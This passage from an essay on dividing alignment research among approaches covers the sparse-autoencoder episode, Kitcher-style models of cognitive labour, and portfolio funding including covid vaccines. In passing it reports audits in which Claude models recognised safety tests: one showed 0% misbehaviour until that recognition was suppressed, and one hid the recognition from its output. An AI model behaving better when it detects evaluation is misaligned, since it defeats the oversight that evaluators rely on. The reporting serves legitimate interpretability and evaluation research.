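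The team then tried a practical test, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of one of Google's Gemma models, then tested the classifiers on new datasets and on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the activity at once. The team expected a classifier restricted to a few readable latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant quirks of the training data.

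Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A classifier using about twenty latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information.

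SAEs did help the team spot misleading patterns in its own datasets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could do about as well at that task too. Other groups had disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, stopped prioritizing basic research on them, and speculated that the field had over-invested. They also said SAEs weren't useless and some people should keep working on them.

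One critic thought the test was unfair because even a perfect SAE, which split a model's activity into exactly the right concepts, might not give a better classifier than a linear probe. The result could therefore be evidence against interpretability in general rather than against SAEs. Nanda replied that the change of mind was based on several failed applications and known technical faults, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't have been so hard to find uses for them.

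### The turn to pragmatic work

By December 2025, the same team had drawn a broader lesson. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends testing research against "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. It advises researchers who are exploring out of curiosity to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they have found.

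Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misbehaviour in safety tests was 0% because it could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activity on two prompts, one about a test and one not, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method, despite years of work on them.

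In the comments, alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to the style of reasoning behind the new approach. He argued that asking how a project will have an impact within ten years steers people away from major scientific discoveries, whose uses are nearly impossible to foresee. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Ngo also worried that a generation of safety researchers had stopped trying to understand intelligence at a fundamental level, and might give up on that goal before knowing what it was.

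Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that many people simply believe that incremental work can substantially reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world is incremental. Ngo clarified that the harshest criticism was for other parts of the field, such as demonstrations meant to persuade politicians. Ngo still wanted more work aimed at scientific understanding, and thought that engineering approaches depend too much on luck. Shah thought those approaches were clearly worthwhile on average, although any one of them might backfire.

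This disagreement bears on crowding, though neither of them spells out how. People who all pick projects by asking the same questions about impact, deadlines and comparative advantage will tend to reject the same kinds of project, even if each thinks for herself. Their shared method of choosing is a common cause, much as the programmers' shared idea of what is hard was.

The two sides also disagree about what other people are doing. Ngo sees a field dominated by incremental thinking. The DeepMind team thinks most interpretability researchers favour curiosity-driven basic science, so it recommends that the next researcher be more pragmatic, though it says ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several. The team's view of the field was probably accurate at the time, since Arb Research estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability.

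In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team, like DeepMind's, had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks and towards work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey argues that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and that real incidents of misbehaviour have created a need for people who can find the cause. These arguments rest on evidence and differ from DeepMind's, as we would expect if the teams had reached the same conclusion through reasoning. But members of the two teams had read and commented on each other's work, so their decisions weren't independent. Whatever the reasons, two of the best-known interpretability teams have now left the same ambitious bet within about a year of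 each other. Advising the next researcher to be more pragmatic made sense when few people were following that advice, but it becomes worse advice as more people do.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

Researchers still use SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) said they had become a valuable tool and introduced a new variant. Nanda thinks they are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods once researchers know which concept they are looking for.

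They also have newer competitors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

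Researchers still disagree about how sound the original idea was. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best recent evidence in its favour. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents and found that larger ones recovered many of the features in smaller ones, as they would if the features were real. This counts against a common complaint that SAEs of different sizes find different features, which would suggest that the features aren't really in the network. The SAEs came from two models that turn text into numerical representations, so the finding may not extend to the models that people worry about most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the literature, attributes many apparent disagreements to differences in how studies were set up, and says that some matched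 comparisons are still missing. New technical problems also keep turning up, as the title of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests.

The most radical challenge is to the assumption that motivated SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the classic evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague found it in 2019, and Cammarata never saw another circuit of its kind. Cammarata now argues that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons to detect cars, so the car feature was never stored there.

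If neurons are readable after all, there is much less need for a second network to untangle them. In a preliminary check of a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main function and only 2 to 4% are still not understood. In 2023, an automated method found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence that individual neurons are concise and predictable enough to study directly. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one distinguishes one function from several. Cammarata also co-wrote the second paper, so the two aren't independent confirmation.

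### A correlated failure or a sensible bet

The projects that used SAEs, or methods derived from them, all assumed that this approach could split a network's activity into clean and useful concepts. When that assumption became doubtful, every team ran into trouble at once. In that sense, the failure was correlated, although it was only partial because the method still had some uses.

Herding explains only part of the crowding. The people who started the work had direct evidence that neurons were hard to read. When Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. If Cammarata is right, those ratings reflected poor tools and unusual models, and separate teams made the same honest mistake, more like the programmers than the diners.

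People further from the work did judge it by how many researchers had joined. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, an outsider asked what to make of new papers questioning whether SAEs learn anything meaningful. The outsider guessed that about half of mechanistic interpretability was work on SAEs, and thought it unlikely that so many talented people had gone astray. This is the third researcher's inference in a cascade. People who knew the work replied by discussing the evidence instead. One new result was that SAEs score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. Commenters pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023, and that high scores go mostly to features that respond to a single word, which are easy to explain and turn up even in a random network.

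The field revised its view fairly quickly. DeepMind published its negative results about a year and a half after Anthropic's first results, making them available for others to use. Having many researchers on the same project also helped the field change its view. In the DeepMind report, Smith and colleagues say that their own test wouldn't have been enough to make them change course, and that the other negative results mattered. Some of that support was less independent than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind report and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

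The field could probably have found this out sooner and with fewer people. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team progressed much more slowly than it could have because it measured the wrong thing. Linear probes already existed, and a handful of researchers could have compared SAEs with them in early 2024. Instead, several teams competed to improve the same uninformative score. It was reasonable for a few teams to try SAEs. The evidence for over-investment concerns those who joined later, before anyone had shown that the method could beat a simple alternative.

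This was also an easy case, because researchers could test the promised benefits on existing models. If a shared assumption is about how superhuman systems will behave, there may be no baseline like a linear probe to compare against, and many researchers could keep relying on the assumption for much longer before learning that it was wrong.

The earlier concentration on reinforcement learning, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside criticised in the 2022 debate about diversification, is harder to judge. No single experiment could have shown whether it was a mistake, since that depended on what kind of AI developers would end up building. Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models follow human preferences and to train them to reason through problems, so the early work looks more useful than it did in 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside may still have been right that too many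 people were doing it. But if safety researchers had all abandoned it in response, few of them would have understood it when developers began using it in language models.

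## How researchers could divide themselves among approaches

For a crowded approach such as reinforcement learning, the harder questions are how many people should stay on it and how researchers who choose their own projects could reach that number.

### Kitcher's model

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. Method I uses X-ray photographs, and method II uses guesswork and toy models. All the chemists agree that method I is more likely to work, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

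Suppose there are N chemists, and n of them work on method i. In the simpler version of Kitcher's model, the method succeeds with probability

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the chance of success rises as people are added. This is the earlier common-cause formula in different notation, where pᵢ is the chance that the shared assumption is true and 1 − e^(−k) is each researcher's chance of success if it is.

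Take N = 100, k = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. Each researcher then has about an 18% chance of success if her method can work at all, and ten people are enough to give a method 86% of its full chance. To find the best division, move people from method I to method II for as long as the next person adds more there. The moves should stop when one more person would add the same to either method, which happens when p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N − n)). Taking logarithms gives the best number for method I:

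n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k = (20 + 0.69) / 0.4 ≈ 52

A split of 52 to 48 gives the field about a 90% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses method I. The split is nearly even, although one method is twice as promising as the other, because both have far more people than they need. The exact split hardly matters for the same reason. A 90–10 split gives 86%, so the first ten people on method II add 26 percentage points and the next 38 add only four. A field with everyone on one approach can therefore get most of the benefit of diversifying by putting a small team on another.

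The 90% figure is the sum of 60% and 30%, which is correct only because Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. He calls the assumption nontrivial but says that dropping it complicates the algebra without changing the general conclusions. Dropping it does change how much the field gains from the split. If the two methods' prospects are independent, the same split gives a 72% chance of success. If method II can work only in worlds where method I works too, the chance is 60%, the same as putting everyone on method I. The second team's value therefore depends much more on whether it would fail for different reasons from the first than on its exact size.

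### When a field should concentrate

Under Kitcher's formula, everyone should use method I if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is larger than kN. With the same two methods but a k of 0.005, each researcher has only a 0.5% chance of success even if her method can work. In a field of 100, nobody should then use method II, and the first person should switch only when the field has grown to about 140. An alternative can have a reasonable chance of being right and still not be worth staffing, because people would do more good on the better method.

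In that version of the model, the first person on a method always adds the most. Some research is different. A lone researcher on a new approach may have nobody to check her work, no shared tools and no students, and make little progress until others join. Kitcher's second version allows for critical mass, the number of researchers below which an approach makes little progress. If a method needs m people to reach its full chance, then with n people, where n is less than m, it succeeds with probability

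pᵢ(n) = pᵢ[3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³]

The chance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as n approaches m. Adding people beyond m has no effect. The next table uses the same 100 researchers and two methods.

| People each method needs | Everyone on method I | Even split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 90% | 90% (50–50, among others) |
| 80 | 60% | 62% | 67% (69–31) |
| 100 | 60% | 45% | 60% (100–0) |
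| 200 | 30% | 14% | 30% (100–0) |

If each method needs 40 people, the field can fully staff both. If each needs 80, the field does best by splitting its researchers between them, even though each method then has somewhat less than its full chance of success. If a method needs the whole field, splitting the researchers only makes the most promising method less likely to succeed.

Alignment researchers could spread themselves across too many approaches as well as crowd into too few. Arb Research counted about 70 agendas, some with fewer than ten people. If an approach needs 40 people to make progress, ten agendas with four people each would add very little to the field's chance of success. Nobody has measured how many people an alignment approach needs, and the number surely differs between a mathematical theory and a programme of experiments on large models.

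The need for a critical mass also makes it hard for researchers to leave a crowded approach. Suppose each method needs 40 people and all 100 researchers are on method I. One person who moves to method II raises the field's chance of success by about 0.06 percentage points, while 40 who move together raise it by 30 points. Since moving alone achieves almost nothing, everyone would stay on method I. Kitcher's remedy is for whole laboratories to move when their directors do. That gives directors a lot of power over other people's careers, but groups of colleagues could get the same result by agreeing to move together.

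Concentration is also better when an approach has several parts that must all work. Suppose there are two approaches with three parts each, and exactly one approach is sound, with even odds on which. Each part of the sound approach has an 80% chance of working if 30 people are on that approach, and a 40% chance if 15 are. Putting all 30 people on one approach then gives a 26% chance of success, while putting 15 on each gives 6%.

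The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf showed that a scientific community can get stuck on an inferior theory if theories become more attractive as more scientists adopt them. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) discusses their work and also points out that Kitcher takes the list of approaches as given, although somebody has to invent each new approach, and doing so takes time away from developing the old ones. A field that divides itself perfectly between two approaches could still be neglecting a third that nobody has thought of.

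### Truth-seekers, prize-seekers and altruists

How close a field comes to the best split depends on what its researchers want. Kitcher compares three kinds of researcher. The first kind wants to be using the method that works, so they all pick method I. Telling them how many others have picked it doesn't change this, because method I only becomes more likely to succeed as more people work on it.

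The second kind of researcher wants to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning, so this researcher compares each method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When everyone uses method I, each person has a 0.6% chance of the prize, while the first person to leave would have a 5.4% chance. People keep leaving until the two chances are about equal. If both methods are fully staffed and n people use method I, that happens when 0.6/n = 0.3/(100 − n), or with about 67 people on method I and 33 on the other.

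Kitcher's third kind is the altruist, who will work on a theory she considers inferior if that serves the group's goal. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but a few, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if they were wrong about the balance of evidence at the time.

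The next table compares the three kinds when methods respond quickly to extra people (k = 0.2) and when they respond more slowly (k = 0.03).

| What each researcher maximises | Quick methods | Slower methods |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that her method works | 100–0, success 60% | 100–0, success 57% |
| Her own chance of the prize | 67–33, success 90% | 80–20, success 68% |
| The field's chance of success | 52–48, success 90% | 62–38, success 71% |

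Prize-seekers do almost as well as altruists. Somewhat too many of them choose the better method, because part of what a newcomer gains there is a prize that a colleague would otherwise have won. An altruist doesn't count that part, since it does the world no good. Prize-seekers also do badly when methods need a critical mass of researchers. If each method needs 40 people and everyone is on method I, a prize-seeker who switched by herself would cut her chance of winning by about nine tenths. Each switcher would gain only if at least 14 people switched together.

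Science already gives prizes in roughly this way, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this custom, the priority rule, suits research well because a second success usually adds little to the first. He compares it with a scheme that rewards each scientist according to how much she raises her own project's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg's *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) reports that the priority rule sends more people to the most promising project than that scheme does, and so comes closer to the best division.

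Rewarding researchers for their contributions to a single project ignores what happens in the others. If both of Kitcher's methods could succeed independently, method II would be redundant in the 60% of cases where method I worked, while method I would be redundant in only 30%. A few more people should therefore work on method I than if we looked only at its own success curve. An altruist who measures her contribution to the whole field already accounts for this.

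The priority rule has weaknesses that matter to someone considering a neglected approach. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, note that credit goes to whoever becomes known as the first discoverer. Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, but few physicists noticed, and John Bell got the credit when he found it again in 1964. A researcher with few colleagues has few people to spread the news, so the credit she can expect from a neglected approach may be smaller than Strevens's model assumes. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Romero argues that the rule also discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments. Interpretability researchers needed several negative results before they reconsidered sparse autoencoders, and a field that rewards only the first result could take longer to do so.

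### What researchers can't see

All these models assume that each researcher knows how many people are working on every approach and how adding more would change its prospects. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists know either of these things outside very small fields, and simulated what happens when they don't.

One simulation placed 500 researchers at random on a grid, where those closer together were more likely to hear about each other's work. Two projects had the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. Each researcher in turn looked at the colleagues within a certain distance and chose the project where she would contribute most. When everyone could see everyone else, most researchers worked on the harder project, as they should have.

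The fewer colleagues each researcher could see, the more researchers chose the easier project. Once each could see little more than a third of the others, most worked on the easier project, and when each could see less than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one. A researcher who sees only a few colleagues thinks both projects have almost nobody working on them, and in that situation an extra person does more good on the easier project. Although every researcher was trying to maximise her marginal contribution, the field divided itself no better than it would have through herding.

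Researchers can't reliably estimate how many people work on each approach by using their colleagues as a sample, because people mostly know others who do similar work. They would also need to know the size of the whole field, and the counts of alignment researchers described earlier differ by hundreds of people depending on whom the compilers included.

Disagreement about how easy each project was did less damage. Muldoon and Weisberg let researchers' beliefs about this vary, while keeping the average belief correct. In fields of 500, even the widest disagreement put only 7% of people on the wrong project in one case and nearly 12% in another, mostly because too many chose the easier one. Smaller fields were more sensitive to disagreement. With 50 people, a slight disagreement misplaced about 17%, this time towards the harder project. Still, for a field with hundreds of members, these results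 suggest that finding out where everyone is working matters more than agreeing on how easy each project is.

Muldoon and Weisberg also object to giving each method an objective probability of success. A method either rests on sound assumptions or it doesn't, they argue, so a 30% chance of success can only describe what someone believes. This is a fair criticism of models in which everyone shares one objective probability, but it doesn't undermine the case for dividing a field, because people who don't know which assumption is true still have to choose a method based on what they believe.

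The same two philosophers, Weisberg and Muldoon, dropped the fixed list of projects in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), which treats research as exploring a hilly landscape. Each spot is an approach, its height is the importance of what scientists would learn there, and nobody knows the height until someone has tried it. Followers, simulated scientists who were drawn to what others had already found, did worse than scientists who ignored each other. Mavericks, who avoided approaches that others had taken, did far better than either. Mavericks also made followers more productive, so a mixture of the two was often ideal.

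The maverick's rule is attractive because she only needs to know what people have already tried. But it would be rash to apply it everywhere, because in the landscape model one researcher can get something from a different approach alone, while a long-shot bet may need a team. Pöyhönen (2017) extended the model and found that learning from others and having a variety of research styles helped only when the problems were hard enough, which may well be true of alignment.

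### When everyone reasons alike

Altruistic researchers would still have trouble coordinating even if they could see the whole field and agreed on the odds. Suppose, with Kitcher's first set of numbers, that all 100 work on method I and learn at the same time that method II is neglected. Each correctly works out that, if the others stay, she would add about five percentage points to the field's chance of success by moving and almost nothing by staying. But if all of them move, method I is left empty and the field's chance falls from 60% to 30%. They could later all move back for the same reason.

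Similar people with the same information will often reach the same conclusion at the same time, so a researcher shouldn't assume everyone else will stay on their current approach. She can instead ask which rule would work best if everyone like her followed it. "Move to the neglected approach" fails that test because they would often all move at once.

A better rule is for each researcher to choose at random with the right odds, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If each of the 100 gives method I a 52% chance, the number who choose it will typically be within about five of 52, and the field's chance of success is still about 90%. Random choice barely lowers a large field's chance of success, because the approaches don't need exact numbers of people.

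Choosing at random works less well for small groups. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The result is worth 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same one. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, the average is 1.5, which is the most they can achieve by following the same rule without communicating. This is half a point less than if they always served different groups, because they choose the same group half the time.

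If researchers are all in the same position and want the same outcome, and flipping the coin is the best rule they can all follow identically, then no single researcher can improve the outcome by ignoring the coin while the rest follow it. This follows from a 1998 proof by the economist Andrew McLennan that the best such rule is also an equilibrium in any game of this kind.

If everyone else follows the best shared rule, an altruist can't do more good by breaking it alone. To see why, suppose everyone uses the best odds, but one researcher could help by always choosing method II. Then everyone could tilt their own odds slightly towards method II. If the tilt is small enough, it will almost never change more than one person's choice, and when it changes one, the group gains on average. The tilted odds would therefore be better than the original ones, which contradicts the assumption that the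 original odds were the best.

Emmons and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that a shared rule is an equilibrium even if it is only better than slightly different shared rules. A group could therefore reach an equilibrium through small adjustments, without comparing every possible rule. They also found that, in a broad class of these games, if the shared rule involves any randomness, players can do better by agreeing to follow different rules. For example, the two taxis could agree that one goes home and the other to work.

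Choosing at random can also be worse than everyone taking the same unambitious action. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all take action A, slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes action B and the other nine take C, and nothing otherwise. If they can't assign roles and each randomises between B and C, they get exactly one B at most about 39% of the time, so they should all take A. Researchers face a similar choice when an ambitious plan needs one person in each of several roles and they have no way to agree who does what.

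Researchers, unlike the robots, can usually talk or take turns. Suppose they choose one after another, and each sees all the earlier choices. With Kitcher's first set of numbers, the first four pick method I. Method I is then crowded enough that the fifth does more good on method II, and the rest alternate between the two methods until they reach the best split of 52 to 48. Muldoon and Weisberg used a similar procedure, with researchers choosing in random order over ten rounds. When everyone could see the whole field, the researchers divided themselves as Kitcher's and Strevens's models predict.

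Researchers finish projects and degrees at different times, so their choices of approach are already somewhat staggered. The danger is greatest when something makes many of them choose at once, such as a widely read argument or a prominent team's change of direction. An altruistic researcher who wants to respond to such an argument can wait a few months to see who else has switched approaches.

Declaring plans publicly works faster than waiting to see what others choose. A researcher could publish what she plans to work on, when she will start and which assumptions the project needs, so that others can consider this before choosing their own work. If an approach needs critical mass, she could make a conditional promise, such as "I will move if 13 others do." That way, nobody risks moving alone and achieving nothing. Declarations can also start the kind of cascade described earlier if people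 treat them as evidence about which approach will work. It would help if she also published her private estimate of the approach's odds, because others could then see whether she chose it for its promise or because it had too few people.

### Keeping an approach alive long enough

A good division at the start won't last if researchers abandon an approach after its first bad results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in simulations. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) illustrates it with the example of doctors who had to find out whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers.

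*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the 2007 version of the model. Researchers choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. Each starts with a random opinion, uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, and updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Evidence about the new treatment comes only from researchers who use it, so if a run of bad luck persuades everyone to stop, the mistake becomes permanent.

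In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else wrongly gave up on a better new treatment more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each person heard only from two neighbours. Misleading results spread slowly in the ring, so some people kept using the new treatment long enough for better evidence to arrive. However, fully connected groups of ten settled about five times as fast. Stubborn initial opinions also protected the group from this mistake, but when Zollman combined stubbornness with isolation, researchers could stay divided indefinitely and never settle on the better treatment. He concluded that a field needs diversity that lasts only until the evidence is good.

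This doesn't show that alignment researchers should talk to each other less. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings, and found that limited communication helped only in a small range of them. With ten researchers, the benefit disappeared once the new treatment worked 52.5% of the time instead of 50.1%. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, rings found the better treatment in 100% of runs and fully connected groups in 99.12%, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected groups.

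Withholding results still helped when there were few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the options. A small alignment agenda may fit that description. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better, because people in that position need more data. They recommend having researchers who keep investigating both options even when one looks worse, and requiring stronger evidence before dropping an option. Zollman's broader point, that a field needs a period of diversity, held up in all the models they examined.

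Too few researchers may persist with approaches that look worse. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) challenges the idea that science works best when scientists choose their research for themselves. In its simulations, a researcher usually takes the option with the best record so far and occasionally tries the other. If the other option really is worse, trying it gives her worse results on average, but everyone who hears the result learns from it. Each researcher therefore has a reason to leave exploration to her colleagues, and the group explores too little. Communication was also more useful when researchers explored more. When they rarely explored, groups did better if each researcher heard from only two neighbors than if everyone heard from everyone, but when they explored often, the fully connected groups did better. Rosenstock and colleagues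 found that both effects shrank as the better option became easier to identify.

An altruist has no reason to leave exploration to others, since she counts what they learn from her as part of the benefit. In the simulations, every use of a treatment yields some evidence about which one is better, but an alignment project about the behaviour of superhuman systems may yield almost none for years. Its researchers therefore can't rely on results to decide when to stop. They would do better to decide in advance how long to give the project and what would count as failure.

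### A procedure for one researcher

Kitcher's model leaves out differences in talent and interest, which often matter as much as crowding does to an individual's choice of approach. The following steps consider them along with the other factors.

1. Write down what each candidate project assumes about the paradigm, the threat model and the theory of change. Estimate how likely those assumptions are to be true before looking up what respected people have chosen.
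2. Find out how many people depend on the same assumptions, including people whose technical work looks different. Ask outside one's own circle, since colleagues are a biased sample.
3. Judge how saturated the approach is. Headcount isn't enough. It is a sign of saturation if separate teams keep getting the same result at about the same time, or if someone is already doing every obvious next project. If good ideas sit untouched for a year, the approach still needs people.
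4. Estimate personal fit, meaning one's own chance of success on each project if its assumptions are true. If an approach needs critical mass, estimate this for the team that would really exist.
5. Consider private evidence. An unpublished result that favours a neglected approach deserves its full weight, because others may be neglecting the approach only because they haven't seen it. It is also worth asking people who left the approach why they did, since failed attempts often produce no papers.
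6. Compare the marginal contributions. If they are close, let fit or a coin decide. Then tell others, and set a date for reconsidering.

A researcher who is unusually good at an approach can have reason to join it even if it is more crowded than the alternative. If each person on an approach has a 10% chance of success given that its assumption is true, a researcher who is three times as good at it as at the alternative should accept about ten more competitors there than on the alternative. If each person's chance is 1%, she should accept about 109 more. Exceptional skill is therefore a good reason to join a popular approach that is very difficult, but a weaker reason to join one that is nearly finished.

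Suppose a researcher is choosing between approach A, which has 80 people, and approach B, which has four. She thinks A's assumption is 40% likely to be true and B's 10%, independently of each other. If an approach's assumption is true, each person already working on it has a 5% chance of success. She is unusually good at A, where her own chance would be 10%, compared with 4% at B. If one success is enough, her contributions to the field's chance of success are:

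- approach A: 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.95^80 × 0.98 ≈ 0.06%
- approach B: 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.95^4 × 0.61 ≈ 0.20%

The last factor in each line is the chance that everyone on the other approach fails. B is three times as good a choice for her as A, even though A is more likely to be right and she is better at A.

As in the earlier example, the answer can reverse if the work is harder. If everyone's chances, including hers, are a fifth as high, A contributes about 0.36% and B only 0.06%. Before committing three years to either approach, she can get some idea of how hard the work is by asking people who work on A how often another team has reached a result before them.

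## How a funder can spread its bets

A funder with several hundred proposals can see much of the field at once and choose a combination of projects, while a researcher chooses one project and has to guess what most of her colleagues are doing. The funder wastes that advantage if it scores each proposal separately and funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out.

### Scoring proposals together

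Suppose a funder can afford two of three grants, and one success is enough. Grants A and B share an assumption that has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 75% chance of working, so each has a 30% chance overall. Grant C rests on an independent assumption and has an 18% chance of working.

| Grants funded | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| A and B | 37.5% |
| A and C | 42.6% |

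Reviewers who score the proposals one at a time will pick A and B. But once A is funded, funding B raises the chance that at least one project succeeds by 7.5 percentage points, while funding C raises it by 12.6. B is a stronger proposal than C, but it mostly succeeds when A does.

If S is the set of projects that already have money, from this funder or any other, and V is the expected value of a set, then

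portfolio score of a proposal = V(S with the proposal) − V(S)

A proposal's marginal contribution depends on which proposals the panel has already chosen, so the panel can't rank everything once and work down the list. It can choose the best proposal, rescore the rest, and choose again.

That procedure goes wrong when projects depend on each other. Two halves of a method may each add nothing alone, so the panel would never pick the first half. The panel can also keep projects it should drop. Suppose two grants each add 2 units of value after their own costs, and both need a computing cluster that costs 5. Each grant looks worth keeping, because dropping only one loses 2 units and saves nothing on the cluster, but dropping both loses 4 and saves 5. Francetich and Gambardella recommend assessing projects in blocks when they share management costs in this way.

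The choice between B and C also depends on how likely the panel thinks the shared assumption is to be true. Above about 56%, B adds more than C and the funder should concentrate its bets. A panel could therefore ask reviewers to estimate each team's chance of success if its assumptions hold, then agree on one probability for each assumption and apply it to every proposal that needs it. Reviewers usually make these two judgements together, so one may treat an assumption as certain while another doubts it, and the scores will depend partly on which reviewer read each proposal.

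### How governments chose covid-19 vaccines

Vaccine development is the best-documented case of this kind of funding. In 2020 Operation Warp Speed, the American government's covid-19 vaccine programme, backed six candidates, two for each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a harmless virus as a carrier, and Novavax and Sanofi–GSK used a protein. Backing two candidates per technology protected the programme if one company failed, and backing three technologies protected it if a whole technology failed.

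The two candidates on each platform had similar results. Both RNA vaccines received authorisation in December 2020. Both carrier-virus vaccines turned out to cause a rare clotting disorder, and both protein vaccines arrived late. Three pairs are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if much of the risk came from the platform.

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, worked out how many candidates each country should have backed. Their model has nested layers of risk like those described earlier for alignment projects, and a candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any layer. These are their estimates from August 2020:

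| Layer | Chance that nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Any vaccine against this virus | 90% |
| Platform | 80% for established platforms, 60% for RNA, 40% for DNA |
| Subcategory of the platform | 80% |
| Individual candidate | 50% in the last phase of trials, 14% before human trials |

A candidate in the last phase of trials on an established platform therefore has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 29% chance of success, and an equally advanced RNA candidate has a 22% chance. Suppose a government has already backed one candidate on an established platform. Adding another from the same subcategory raises the chance of at least one success to 43.2%. Adding the RNA candidate raises it slightly more, to 43.5%, even though that candidate is less likely to succeed on its own. Adding a candidate on a second established platform raises it the most, to 48.4%.

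Using these estimates, Ahuja and colleagues found that the United States should have paid for manufacturing capacity for 27 candidates, at a cost of about $170 per person and an expected benefit of $923 per person. The first candidates added the most benefit. With half the money, the best American portfolio had 18 candidates and an expected benefit of $775 per person, 84% of the benefit from 27 candidates.

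They also tested what happens when candidates in the same subcategory are more likely to fail together. The best American portfolio grew from 27 candidates to 30, and the average across all countries rose from about 9 to 14. They attribute this to diversification, but the test also changed the odds of success. They doubled each subcategory's chance of failure and halved each candidate's, intending to keep the overall odds constant. For a vaccine not yet in human trials, this raises the combined chance of success at these two layers from 11% to 34%. Countries also bought more candidates in a separate test that only made success more likely, so correlation alone can't explain the increase.

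Governments invested less than the model recommended. Ahuja and colleagues estimated in early 2021 that following it would have let the United States finish vaccinating in March of that year instead of July, a benefit of $167 billion. Several vaccines worked, so diversification had not proved critical, and most of that gain came from extra capacity. Ahuja and colleagues say this may have been luck, or they may have underestimated the candidates' chances or the correlation between them. The good result doesn't show that a narrower portfolio would have been safe. Ahuja and colleagues had rated RNA as riskier than the established platforms, yet it produced the first two vaccines authorised in the United States.

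### What alignment funders can't copy

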